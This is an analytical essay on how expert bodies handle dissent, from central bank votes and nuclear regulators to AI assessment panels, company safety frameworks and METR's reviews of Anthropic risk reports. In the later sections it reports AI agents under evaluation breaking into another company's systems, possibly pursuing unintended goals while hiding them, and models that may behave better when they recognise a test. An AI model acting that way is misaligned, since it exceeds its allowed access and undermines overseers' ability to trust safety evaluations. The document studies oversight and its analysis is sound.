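People remember INR's analysts and the head of the Israeli review unit because events proved them right. If 100 dissenters each have a 10% chance of being right, about ten will be right, and popular histories will mostly be about those ten. Including Team B, which was wrong, helps correct for this, but adding one famous failure to a list of famous successes doesn't show how often dissenters are right.

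The same bias can affect statistics. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee has voted on interest rates since 1997. Joe Maher of the consultancy Capital Economics counted 14 times that rates changed direction. In 13 of those cases, at least one member had voted for the move no more than four meetings before the majority did. The count leaves out every dissent that the majority never followed, so it doesn't show that dissenters are excellent forecasters.

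Dissent on the committee is so common that some of it will precede almost any change. Between 1997 and early 2009, 59% of its meetings ended in a split vote. Suppose that, at random, 30% of meetings had a dissent for higher rates and another 30% had one for lower rates. The chance of at least one dissent in the right direction during any four meetings would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Random dissenters would then appear to predict at least 13 of the 14 turning points about 12% of the time. A researcher therefore has to start from all the votes to find out whether dissent is informative.

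### Votes at central banks

The economist Petra Gerlach-Kristen found that disagreement in the Bank of England's interest rate votes from 1997 to 2002 helped to predict later rate changes, even after she accounted for what financial markets expected. She measured disagreement as the average rate the members voted for minus the rate the committee chose. For example, if seven of nine members vote for 5% and two for 5.25%, the measure is about 0.06 percentage points.

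Horváth, Šmídková and Zápal (2010), in *Central Banks' Voting Records and Future Policy*, extended the test to six countries, including 142 British meetings from 1997 to 2009. They used an ordered probit, a model that estimates how each factor changes the chance of each outcome, from a large cut in interest rates to a large rise. Minority votes helped to predict the next decision in all six countries. In the five where the researchers could control for market expectations, the votes added information that markets did not already have.

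They also counted what happened after meetings at which rates stayed the same but at least a quarter of the members dissented.

| Country | Share of all meetings at which rates changed | Share of large dissents followed by the desired change at the next meeting |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 31% | 54% |
| United States | 48% | 54% |
| Poland | 39% | 64% |
| Hungary | 35% | 67% |
| Czech Republic | 34% | 71% |
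| Sweden | 38% | 80% |

A success rate of 54% is better than chance, because the next meeting could bring a rise, a cut or no change. If British rises and cuts were equally common, a dissenter choosing a direction at random would have been right only about 15% of the time. The Swedish figure is less impressive than it looks, because only about 17 of the 90 meetings had any dissent.

In *Is the U.S. Fed Voting Record Informative about Future Monetary Policy?* (Horváth, Šmídková and Zápal, 2012), the same researchers looked more closely at 74 meetings of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee between 1987 and 1996. They used the rates members said they preferred, as later revealed in transcripts, rather than their votes, because members sometimes vote for a decision they don't favour. Their main estimate of how strongly these preferences predicted the next rate decision was 12.25,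 with a standard error of 2.64. For example, where the chance of a rise at the next meeting would otherwise be 25%, it would be about 34% if one of twelve voting members wanted a rate a quarter of a point higher, and about 54% if three did.

The Federal Reserve also provides a rare comparison between people with and without formal standing. Most presidents of its regional banks vote only in some years, but those without a vote still join the discussion and state their preferred interest rate. The non-voters' preferences did not help to predict the next decision. They differed from those of the chairman, Alan Greenspan, by 0.07 percentage points on average, compared with 0.20 for voting members. Perhaps people form more independent opinions when their vote counts. But the voting group also included the Federal Reserve's governors, who always have a vote, so the two groups differed in more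 than their voting rights.

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee has five insiders, who work for the Bank, and four outside experts. Gerlach-Kristen (2009), in *Outsiders at the Bank of England's MPC*, found that outsiders dissented more often than insiders, and that only the outsiders' dissents helped to forecast rate changes. But outsiders can also be wrong for years. MNI, a financial news service, counted 27 votes between 2013 and 2018 for a higher rate than the committee chose, all by outsiders. Outsiders voted for rises in 2014 and 2015, but the next change, in August 2016, was a cut.

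These studies show that dissenters often anticipate what their colleagues will do, but not that they are right about the economy. The majority might follow because the dissenters persuaded it, or because both sides saw new data. If the committee then raised rates and that turned out to be a mistake, the dissent would still count as a success in these studies. An AI panel that used its own later estimates to judge its dissenters would have the same problem.

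Horváth and colleagues also simulated a committee for which they knew the best interest rate, so they could measure accuracy. Each member received a noisy signal of the best rate. In one version members based their votes on their own signals, and in another they gave weight to the chair's proposal. The table shows the average squared distance between the chosen rate and the best one for a committee of five.

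| What members know | Members vote independently | Members defer to the chair |
|---|---|---|
| All equally well informed | 0.027 | 0.033 |
| All equally badly informed | 0.048 | 0.052 |
| Chair better informed than the others | 0.041 | 0.036 |

Independent voting worked better unless the chair knew more than everyone else. Dissent predicted later changes only when members voted independently, because members who deferred to the chair seldom revealed what they knew. These results depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that a panel should worry if its members nearly always agree with the chair.

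### Differing professional opinions at the nuclear regulator

Unlike a central banker who loses a vote, a dissenting employee at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates nuclear power plants, has a right to a reply. An employee who disagrees with a decision on a technical, legal or policy matter can file a "differing professional opinion". A manager then appoints a panel of people who did not work on the original decision, and the employee can propose candidates for one of the seats. The panel writes a report, a senior manager gives a written decision, and the employee can appeal. The employee can also ask the NRC to publish the case. This process gives employees the right to trigger an inquiry and receive a written answer, but not to block anything.

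Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the procedure in 2013. New research suggested that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than part of its licence allowed for. Peck argued that the plant should not operate until its owner had resolved the discrepancy. The panel disagreed, because engineers had already assessed the plant against a stronger earthquake on another fault. The NRC rejected Peck's opinion in 2014 and then his appeal. No earthquake has damaged the plant since, but such earthquakes would be rare even if Peck was right, so their absence is little evidence either way.

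An earlier case had a more mixed result. In the early 1990s the NRC engineer Joram Hopenfeld objected to rules that let plants keep using cracked steam generator tubes, which can release radioactive material if they rupture. In 2001 the NRC's independent advisory committee reported that several of his concerns deserved further research, but it did not recommend abandoning the rules. The NRC added the unresolved questions to its research plans. Hopenfeld waited about ten years for this answer, which would be far too long for a dissent about a new AI model.

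Two cases can't show how often such opinions are right. But the procedure creates a file for each dispute, whoever wins, so a researcher could use the published cases to avoid the bias towards dissenters who turned out to be right.

### The 2025 Climate Working Group

Dissenters usually have less power than the majority, but in 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, used government power to promote a minority view. He chose five well-known critics of mainstream climate science to write a report: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. They concluded that warming caused by carbon dioxide appeared to do less economic damage than commonly believed. The Energy Department published their report in July, on the day the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. The proposal cited the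 group's work.

More than 85 climate scientists replied in September with a review of over 400 pages. They argued that the report misrepresented research, left out contrary evidence and was unfit to guide policy. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published their own assessment that month and concluded that the evidence for the 2009 finding had strengthened. By then the Energy Department had dissolved the group, which had not yet published formal answers to its critics.

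Two advocacy organizations, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, had sued over how the department set up the group. In January 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that the department had broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires advisory committees to have balanced membership and open meetings. The ruling was about procedure, so it did not settle any scientific dispute.

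The group's members had relevant qualifications, and some of their claims can be checked against data. But Wright had chosen all five from one side, as the organisers of Team B had done, so their agreement with one another was no evidence that they were right. A government could likewise appoint five sceptics if it wanted to play down AI risk, or five concerned forecasters if it wanted emergency powers.

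### What the more useful dissents had in common

The more useful dissenters usually brought separate information or specialist knowledge. The Energy Department's experts understood centrifuges, and dissent at central banks was informative when members had formed their own views. Expertise alone was not enough, because Team B and the Climate Working Group also had it, but their organisers had selected members for their conclusions. INR and the central bankers were already in place when the disagreement arose.

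It also helped when dissenters made specific claims. INR's analysts said what they thought the tubes were for. Team B's bomber forecast was useful because it let later readers see how wrong the group had been, whereas a general warning about Soviet ambitions was much harder to refute.

The evidence for a duty to answer dissents is weaker. The NRC's procedure requires managers to explain themselves, but nobody has compared its decisions with those of a similar regulator that lacks the procedure. Before Congress voted on the war in 2002, such a duty might have made the other agencies explain why Iraq had done so little to hide its purchases of the tubes.

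## What standing do official assessments of AI give to dissenters?

Intelligence agencies, central banks and nuclear regulators have had decades to work out how to handle dissent. Official assessments of AI are only a few years old, and their rules differ widely. The International AI Safety Report, which Britain launched in 2023, reviews the science for governments around the world. The United Nations (UN) created a scientific panel for a similar purpose in 2025. The European Union (EU) has an expert panel that helps enforce its AI Act. The table compares all three using the degrees of standing described earlier.

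| Body | Who holds the right | What they can demand | Degree of standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report (2024 rules) | Any member of its advisory panel | A note of their differing view in the published report | To be recorded |
| UN scientific panel | Nobody, under its founding resolution | Nothing | None guaranteed |
| EU scientific panel | Any three members | Nothing, since the chair can refuse their request for a hearing | None |
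| EU scientific panel | A third of the members, through the member leading a task | A decision on seeking information from a company, with reasons for any refusal | To receive a written answer |
| EU scientific panel | A majority of the members | An official decision on whether to act on a warning about a model | Close to triggering an inquiry |

Only the International AI Safety Report has offered a right that one person can use alone.

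### The International AI Safety Report

Britain announced the *International AI Safety Report* at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and commissioned Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full version in January 2025, according to the UK government's web page for the report.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out its procedure for handling disagreement. The chair appoints the writers and senior advisers. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN each nominate one member of a 32-member advisory panel, which comments on drafts. The chair tries to reach consensus among the panel but has the final say on the report's scope and wording. Panel members then receive a near-final version, and any who still disagree can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix,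 though the chair does not have to answer it.

The same rules require the report to explain where and why experts in the wider field disagree. The report therefore has separate rules for disagreement in the field and for dissent among its own members, as the UN climate panel does.

The interim version, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, followed both rules. Its conclusion acknowledges that experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are, including people losing control of AI, and about when they might happen. A page headed "Differing views" contains two notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. In one, Seoighe objects that the report's tone is "excessively negative" and that its wording could suggest the outlook is bleak whatever anyone does, which might make the report less useful to policymakers. In the other, Seoighe asks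 for later versions to cover the effects of generative AI on education, democracy and the information people rely on, and calls the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

Unlike the State Department's dissent on Iraq, neither note disputes a particular estimate or piece of evidence, so later events can't show whether Seoighe was right. The page contains no reply to Seoighe. Bengio's note, just before Seoighe's, suggests that the next report should discuss the environment and unequal access to AI, but does not mention human rights.

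The other 31 nominees did not necessarily agree with everything. The contributors write in their conclusion that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", but they don't list the questions or say who was on each side.

One reason for the silence may be that nobody had to take a position, whereas members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee have to vote at every meeting. An adviser who wanted a note in the interim report had to volunteer for it late in the process, knowing that their name and country might appear beside it. Other advisers may have won changes to the draft and had no disagreement left to record. If the chair had asked all 32 nominees for the probability that people will lose control of an AI system by a certain date, they could have disagreed without having to volunteer a dissent.

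The right to a note was also limited to the nominees. More than 40 of the interim report's 75 contributors, including its writers, had no equivalent right. Nor did anyone at an AI company, because Bengio left out industry representatives to avoid conflicts of interest. This was a reasonable precaution, but people inside the companies are the most likely to have unpublished evidence. Bengio invited companies to submit evidence for the full report, but they still could not record a dissent.

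The 2024 rules guaranteed these notes only for the first two versions of the report and called for a review before a third. Dissenters on later versions can rely on the right to a note only if the review kept it.

### The UN's scientific panel

Bengio also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with the journalist Maria Ressa. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years and publish an annual report. No more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. But the resolution has no rule for voting, settling disputes or recording a minority view.

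In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke attributes this gap to politics. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text instead. The AI panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to work out its rules themselves, whereas member governments decide the climate panel's rules.

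The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its mandate more ambitiously than the resolution does. In its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), it says its job is to document scientific "consensus and disagreements". Yet on the same page it describes the content as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member has to endorse every point.

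A member who rejects a finding can point to that disclaimer, but readers can't tell from it which findings anyone rejected, how many members did so, or why. "Broad consensus" could mean that 39 of 40 members agreed, or that 25 did. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large US technology companies. Readers might reasonably want to know whether those four disagreed with the others about, for instance, how far to trust the companies' own safety tests.

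The panel describes some disagreements in the wider field, most openly in economics, but does not reveal where its own members stand. Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy range from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to a scenario of full automation in which output rises about tenfold and wages fall sharply. The panel also cites a survey of economists, AI researchers, policy specialists and superforecasters, who disagreed mostly about what would follow from a given rate of AI progress, not about the rate itself.

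The panel seems to have misreported this survey. The main text gives 1.2% a year as AI's contribution to productivity growth, but a footnote gives the same figure for total productivity growth. The climate panel publishes its review comments, so readers can check whether anyone noticed a problem like this before publication.

Employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. In an early chapter, the panel treats this difference as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. But something other than AI might have hurt young American workers, and the panel concedes in the final chapter that current research supports no clear conclusion about AI's effects on the labour market. A member who doubted the earlier interpretation could have explained why in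 a one-sentence footnote.

The panel also notes that some experts see AI-enabled interference in recent elections and that others contest this. It does not identify either group or indicate its size.

The panel describes no disagreement about loss of control, a subject that divides sceptical and concerned forecasters. It writes that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as they gain autonomy, and warns that the gap between AI's abilities and methods for managing risk may lead to catastrophic outcomes. It gives no probability, so a member who put the risk at 0.1% and another who put it at 50% could both have accepted the text. Two years earlier, the interim report that Bengio chaired had stated plainly that experts disagreed on how likely such outcomes were.

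The two assessments also may not be fully independent. The panel cites the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report at least seven times, and Bengio is a leader of both projects. If the panel has repeated a mistake from the earlier report, its agreement is no evidence that the claim is correct, but a dissenter will still have to argue against what looks like two separate authorities.

### Criticism of the UN panel

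Critics noticed the missing disagreements within about a week. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, object to a "smoothed broad consensus" and argue that 40 experts from different fields and regions should be expected to disagree. They want the panel to explain what counts as consensus and how it handles minority positions. They also want it to present competing views with the basis for each, and to publish its responses to experts' feedback and summaries of its meetings. Published responses would give outside experts something close to a written answer, which even the advisers to the International AI Safety Report were not guaranteed.

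The criticism of the panel's procedure is fair, but the criticism of its report is somewhat overstated, because the report does set out rival economic forecasts. Dignum served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism doesn't come from opponents of the whole idea.

Tucker and colleagues also think the panel gave too much prominence to the most advanced AI and to catastrophic risk, and too little to the harms of existing systems. They note that these priorities match the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. A concerned forecaster might instead complain that the report gives catastrophic risk too little prominence, since it also covers education, agriculture and minority languages. Outsiders can't properly judge either complaint without knowing how the panel's members chose their topics.

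The critics also asked whether governments could filter the panel's findings, as they can with the climate panel's summaries. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* largely answers this by stating that the findings are not subject to UN review or approval. This independence should make it harder for a government to remove a dissent, but it doesn't require the panel to publish one.

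The argument continued after the panel published a brief in September 2026 about a security breach that summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announced the brief, offers two explanations. The immediate one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one is that the way companies now train agents may give them goals that nobody intended, which they then pursue while hiding what they are doing.

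Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, responded that the panel had treated the breach mainly as a failure to align the model rather than a failure of corporate oversight. They also complained about the panel's "structural opacity".

Both explanations can be true, and experts could reasonably disagree about how much weight each deserves. Members could show that disagreement by estimating how much ordinary security measures would reduce the chance of another such breach. A member who answered 90% would probably recommend different policies from one who answered 20%. The announcement instead presents the conclusions, including the claim that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling", as the panel's findings, and does not mention whether any of the 40 members disagreed.

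### Two models for recording dissent

The UN had received a proposal for dissenting footnotes before it created its scientific panel on AI. In May 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended that a committee of experts draft the annual report and a separate advisory council review it. The council could "add footnotes of dissenting opinions". It could also amend the wording with the support of two-thirds of its members, and would need the same majority to approve the final report if it could not reach consensus.

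These powers go far beyond a right to have dissent recorded. Two-thirds of the council could have overruled the scientists on the wording, and any group larger than a third could have blocked the report. The footnotes alone would have been much less risky, because a footnote lets people object without stopping others from publishing a finding. The General Assembly's resolution included neither the council nor the footnotes.

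The climate panel's principles include a useful rule about where a dissent should appear. Differing views on scientific, technical or socio-economic matters belong in the assessment itself where appropriate, while those on policy or procedure go in the report of the meeting. Under a similar rule, an objection to a forecast of job losses would appear in the same document as the forecast. Seoighe's complaint about the tone of the interim report is harder to place, because it concerns both how well the text reflects the evidence and how policymakers might react.

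According to Oweke, the climate panel's assessments take six or seven years, whereas the UN's AI panel produced its preliminary report about three months after its first meeting. But most of the features that slow the climate panel down, such as repeated reviews and line-by-line approval by governments, are separate from the right to a footnote. The AI panel could give members a few days to submit short dissents to a finished draft. It could adopt this rule before its first comprehensive report, which it expects to publish in 2027 (UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

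### How many experts does it take to raise an alarm in the EU?

The EU's panel gives its members a more direct way to turn a concern into official action. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI companies. Their strongest power is to issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a general-purpose AI model may pose a concrete risk in the EU or may meet the legal test for stricter regulation. The alert goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission can respond by demanding information, evaluating the model or requiring the company to reduce the risk.

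An alert needs a majority of all members, which is 31 on a full panel, so a vote of 30 to 5 would fail. Requesting information from a company needs the support of a third of the members, or 20. Three members can ask for a hearing with outside stakeholders, but under the regulation the chair "may", rather than must, have one organised.

The high threshold for an alert protects companies from the unilateralist's curse described earlier, but it may be too high. As an invented example, suppose 60 members judge a model independently, each with a 40% chance of recognising a dangerous model and a 10% chance of wrongly suspecting a harmless one. The table shows how often the number of worried members would reach each threshold.

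| Members required | Dangerous model | Harmless model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Almost 100% | 95% |
| 20 | 88% | Less than one in a million |
| 31 | 4% | Less than one in a million |

If three members were enough to issue an alert, there would be one for almost every model. A majority requirement would miss nearly all the dangerous models. A threshold of one-third would catch most of them with almost no false alarms.

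Real experts would not judge independently, so the true differences are probably smaller. Members can talk before they vote, and a well-informed 40% might persuade enough of the others. They also read many of the same test results, and a flaw in those results could mislead 20 people as easily as one. Still, a false alarm would do fairly little harm, because the AI Office has two weeks to process a complete alert and can close it without taking action.

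The lower threshold for requesting information makes sense, because a worried minority may need more evidence before it can persuade the majority. But 20 worried members cannot make a request on their own, because it has to come from the rapporteur, the member appointed to lead a particular task. The information also has to be necessary for that task. If the request succeeds, only the rapporteur and the task's contributors can see what the company provides. There are usually two contributors, so at least 17 of the 20 members who supported the request would have to rely on their colleagues' account of the evidence.

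If the AI Office refuses a request for information, it must give the panel its reasons. The regulation does not require reasons for closing an alert, even though an alert needs more support than a request and may concern a more urgent danger. Extending the duty to alerts would give the panel's majority a right to a written answer and would let members who had opposed the alert see whether the AI Office shared their doubts.

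The regulation does not provide for published minority opinions. If 30 members of a full panel wanted to issue an alert and 30 did not, the alert would fail, and nobody would be required to disclose that half the panel was worried. The panel could create such a duty in its own rules of procedure, which it has to publish. But its secretariat, which the AI Office jointly provides, must agree to those rules before the panel can adopt them. The office therefore has some influence over how easily members can publicise a disagreement with its decisions.

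Publishing every failed alert could unfairly damage a company whose model was safe. The panel could instead send the vote and both sides' reasons to the AI Office confidentially, then publish them after a fixed delay with any trade secrets removed. The office would learn immediately that 30 experts were worried, and researchers could later check how often such minorities had been right.

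## What standing do dissenters have with AI companies and research funders?

AI companies assess the risks of their own models, so an employee who disputes an assessment may be holding up a product the employer wants to release. Research funders have less money at stake but, like the companies, they usually choose who criticises them and who judges the criticism.

### What the companies' frameworks allow

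Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its experts write a draft and ask colleagues to look for weaknesses in it. The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead.

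Afterwards they must send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the board. An employee's objection can therefore reach people above the chief executive, but normally only after the decision. The exception is when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models already pose similar risks, because the board and the Trust must then approve the report. In either case, nobody has to answer the objection or publish it.

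Outside reviewers have a stronger position. Anthropic asks them to state which of its key claims they reject and why, and they may publish whatever they like except confidential information. But the policy requires outside review only if Anthropic has concluded that a model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public report leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. In other cases the Trust can request a review. The Trust also has to approve the choice of reviewers.

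OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* relies on a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders. According to OpenAI, the group examines reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy the model. The company's leadership can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* points out that the framework does not name the group's members. Outsiders therefore can't tell who made or opposed a recommendation.

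Once a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities, the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a written argument that the model is safe enough. A corporate governance body must accept this argument before general release. The framework has no procedure for a member of that body who disagrees.

| Company | Who can object | To whom | Is the objection written down? | Who decides |
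|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Employees who give feedback | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, then the board and the Trust | Yes, but Anthropic need not publish it | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic | Outside reviewers | The company and the public | Yes, in a published review | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | As a group recommendation | Company leadership, overseen by a board committee |
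| Google DeepMind | The body that reviews the safety argument | Not specified | Not specified | The same body |

None of the three entitles an individual to a published note of dissent, a right that the first editions of the International AI Safety Report gave every member of its advisory panel.

### Dissent and whistleblowing

Whistleblower protection shields people from punishment when they report danger or wrongdoing, but it doesn't give them a right to dissent within an assessment. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking companies to stop using contracts that forbid criticism over risk, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels fail. California's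 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025, protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. Anthropic's policy includes a channel for reports that the company has broken its rules, and in February 2026 the company added a way to make informal inquiries (Anthropic 2026). These protections don't help an employee who thinks the company exaggerates the risk, and even one who thinks the risk is 5% when the report implies 1% may have no violation to report.

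### Anthropic's reviewed risk reports

Anthropic first tried a formal review in 2025, with a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work in ways that could contribute to a later catastrophe. It asked its Alignment Stress-Testing team for an internal review and METR for an outside one (Anthropic, 2025). The stakes were low because the company had already decided that the model was below the threshold at which its policy would require such a report.

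Anthropic published both reviews alongside the report. Its authors largely agreed with the reviewers but did not endorse every concern, and thought more discussion could have settled some of the disagreements. Anthropic chose to publish without waiting for consensus, which was a sensible use of recorded dissent because readers got the objections at the same time as the report.

Claude Opus 4.6 was the next model to go through the process. METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". It mainly disagreed about how much Anthropic could learn from its tests for misaligned behaviour. The model might have behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested there could be more. METR would have been less confident in its conclusion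 if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

METR published two reviews of the report, one of the version it first received and one of a revised version. Readers can compare them to see which objections Anthropic's revisions addressed, which is hard when critics comment privately on a draft.

### Five dissenters in a staff survey

The most revealing disagreement was about a different report, from February 2026, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. Most of the relevant tests were too easy for Opus 4.6, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

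According to the risk report, none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But five of the 16 had initially given an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had changed their minds. It disclosed the five answers in a separate document about the model.

METR checked this account and found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR (2026) treated this as a significant problem because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people considered it less than 50% likely and one did not answer.

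METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* raises several deeper objections to the survey. The lowest available answer was "less than 50%", so the result would have looked the same if all 15 respondents had believed the chance was 40%. METR recommended adding an option below 1% or letting people enter any percentage. The survey's title and wording also hinted at the answer the company expected. METR doubted that employees can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, since its earlier experiments with software developers had shown how hard this is.

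Anthropic's follow-up was also one-sided. Suppose two employees misread the question and answered too high, while two others misread it and answered too low. If the company contacts only those with high answers, it corrects the first two mistakes and leaves the other two. METR had no reason to think Anthropic put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. An assessment body could avoid the problem by asking everyone to confirm their answers and publishing the results from before and after.

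METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate, yet it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It based this view largely on its tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. Those reasons would not have supported the same conclusion about a new model that nobody outside Anthropic had used. A panel that recorded only its members' final estimates would not record this kind of dissent.

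METR expected Anthropic to respond by making clear that an employee had not answered the question and by adding the word "modest" to the description of the software improvements, so it dropped those two objections from its updated review. It kept the rest, including its objection that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. The review led to more accurate reporting of the survey but did not change the estimate of risk.

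The review was also slow. METR received the supporting documents on 6 March and published its conclusions on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

### The August 2026 report

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says that in its next report, in August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR's earlier criticisms may have contributed, but the models had also become more capable. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* says that the company's reasoning still supported "very low" and that it chose the higher rating because of increased uncertainty.

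In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), Claude, the company's own AI model, also reviews the misalignment assessment. Mowshowitz notes that Claude shared one of his concerns, that a company may unintentionally train its models to do well on the tests it uses to check them. Readers can assess that argument on its merits, but they should give little weight to any reassurance from Claude, since the question is whether models like it can be trusted.

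The Trust had not asked for an outside review when the report came out, but METR reviewed two sections. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after receiving Anthropic's comments but kept their conclusions.

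METR's access then improved greatly. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Three weeks later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

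Under Anthropic's policy, a model can cross the threshold for automated research if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October was roughly a doubling. But outside review becomes mandatory only when Anthropic concludes that the threshold has been crossed, so the company has the final say on the point its reviewer disputes.

Greater access also made METR's reasoning harder to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted material. The public version of the 2002 estimate on Iraq left out the dissents, whereas readers of METR's assessment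 can see the dissent but not most of the evidence for it.

### Can a company choose its own critic?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where having lived with or dated someone at the audited firm would normally count as a conflict of interest.

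Anthropic's policy addresses part of this objection. Reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in the company, or a family member, partner or housemate who works there. That rule does not cover friendships or former relationships, which are common in a small field. The Trust must also approve the reviewer, so the executives who sign the risk report cannot make the choice alone.

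The best sign of METR's independence is that its review called the evidence in the February report inadequate while Anthropic still had the power to veto the review. If Anthropic had suppressed a harsher review, people would have noticed that it never appeared, because Anthropic had allowed METR to tell them throughout that a review was under way.

Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic's board can change it after consulting the Trust. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the risk reports still depend largely on what the company chooses to disclose. METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall rating in each of the disputes described above. No reviewer under this arrangement has yet judged the risk too high for the company to continue, and one who did would have no power to stop it.

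### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

Some research funders have gone further than companies and offered to pay people who persuade them they are wrong. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the founders and staff of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published three of its estimates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match humans at almost all mental work. It offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed those estimates.

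| Estimate | Fund's position | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | Not offered |

The fund's own staff would decide whether they had changed their minds, so a stubborn judge would never have to pay. The fund therefore added a panel of superforecasters, chosen by the forecasting company Good Judgment, to review some of the leading entries. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly passed one over, the entrant could still receive at least $200,000. The thresholds also gave entrants a reason to argue for extreme conclusions, as the winner-take-all forecasting prizes described earlier did. An essay that moved the fund from 15% to 10% would have missed the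 $500,000 prize.

Nobody found out how well this would work. FTX collapsed in November 2022, the fund's staff resigned, and the contest ended before its deadline.

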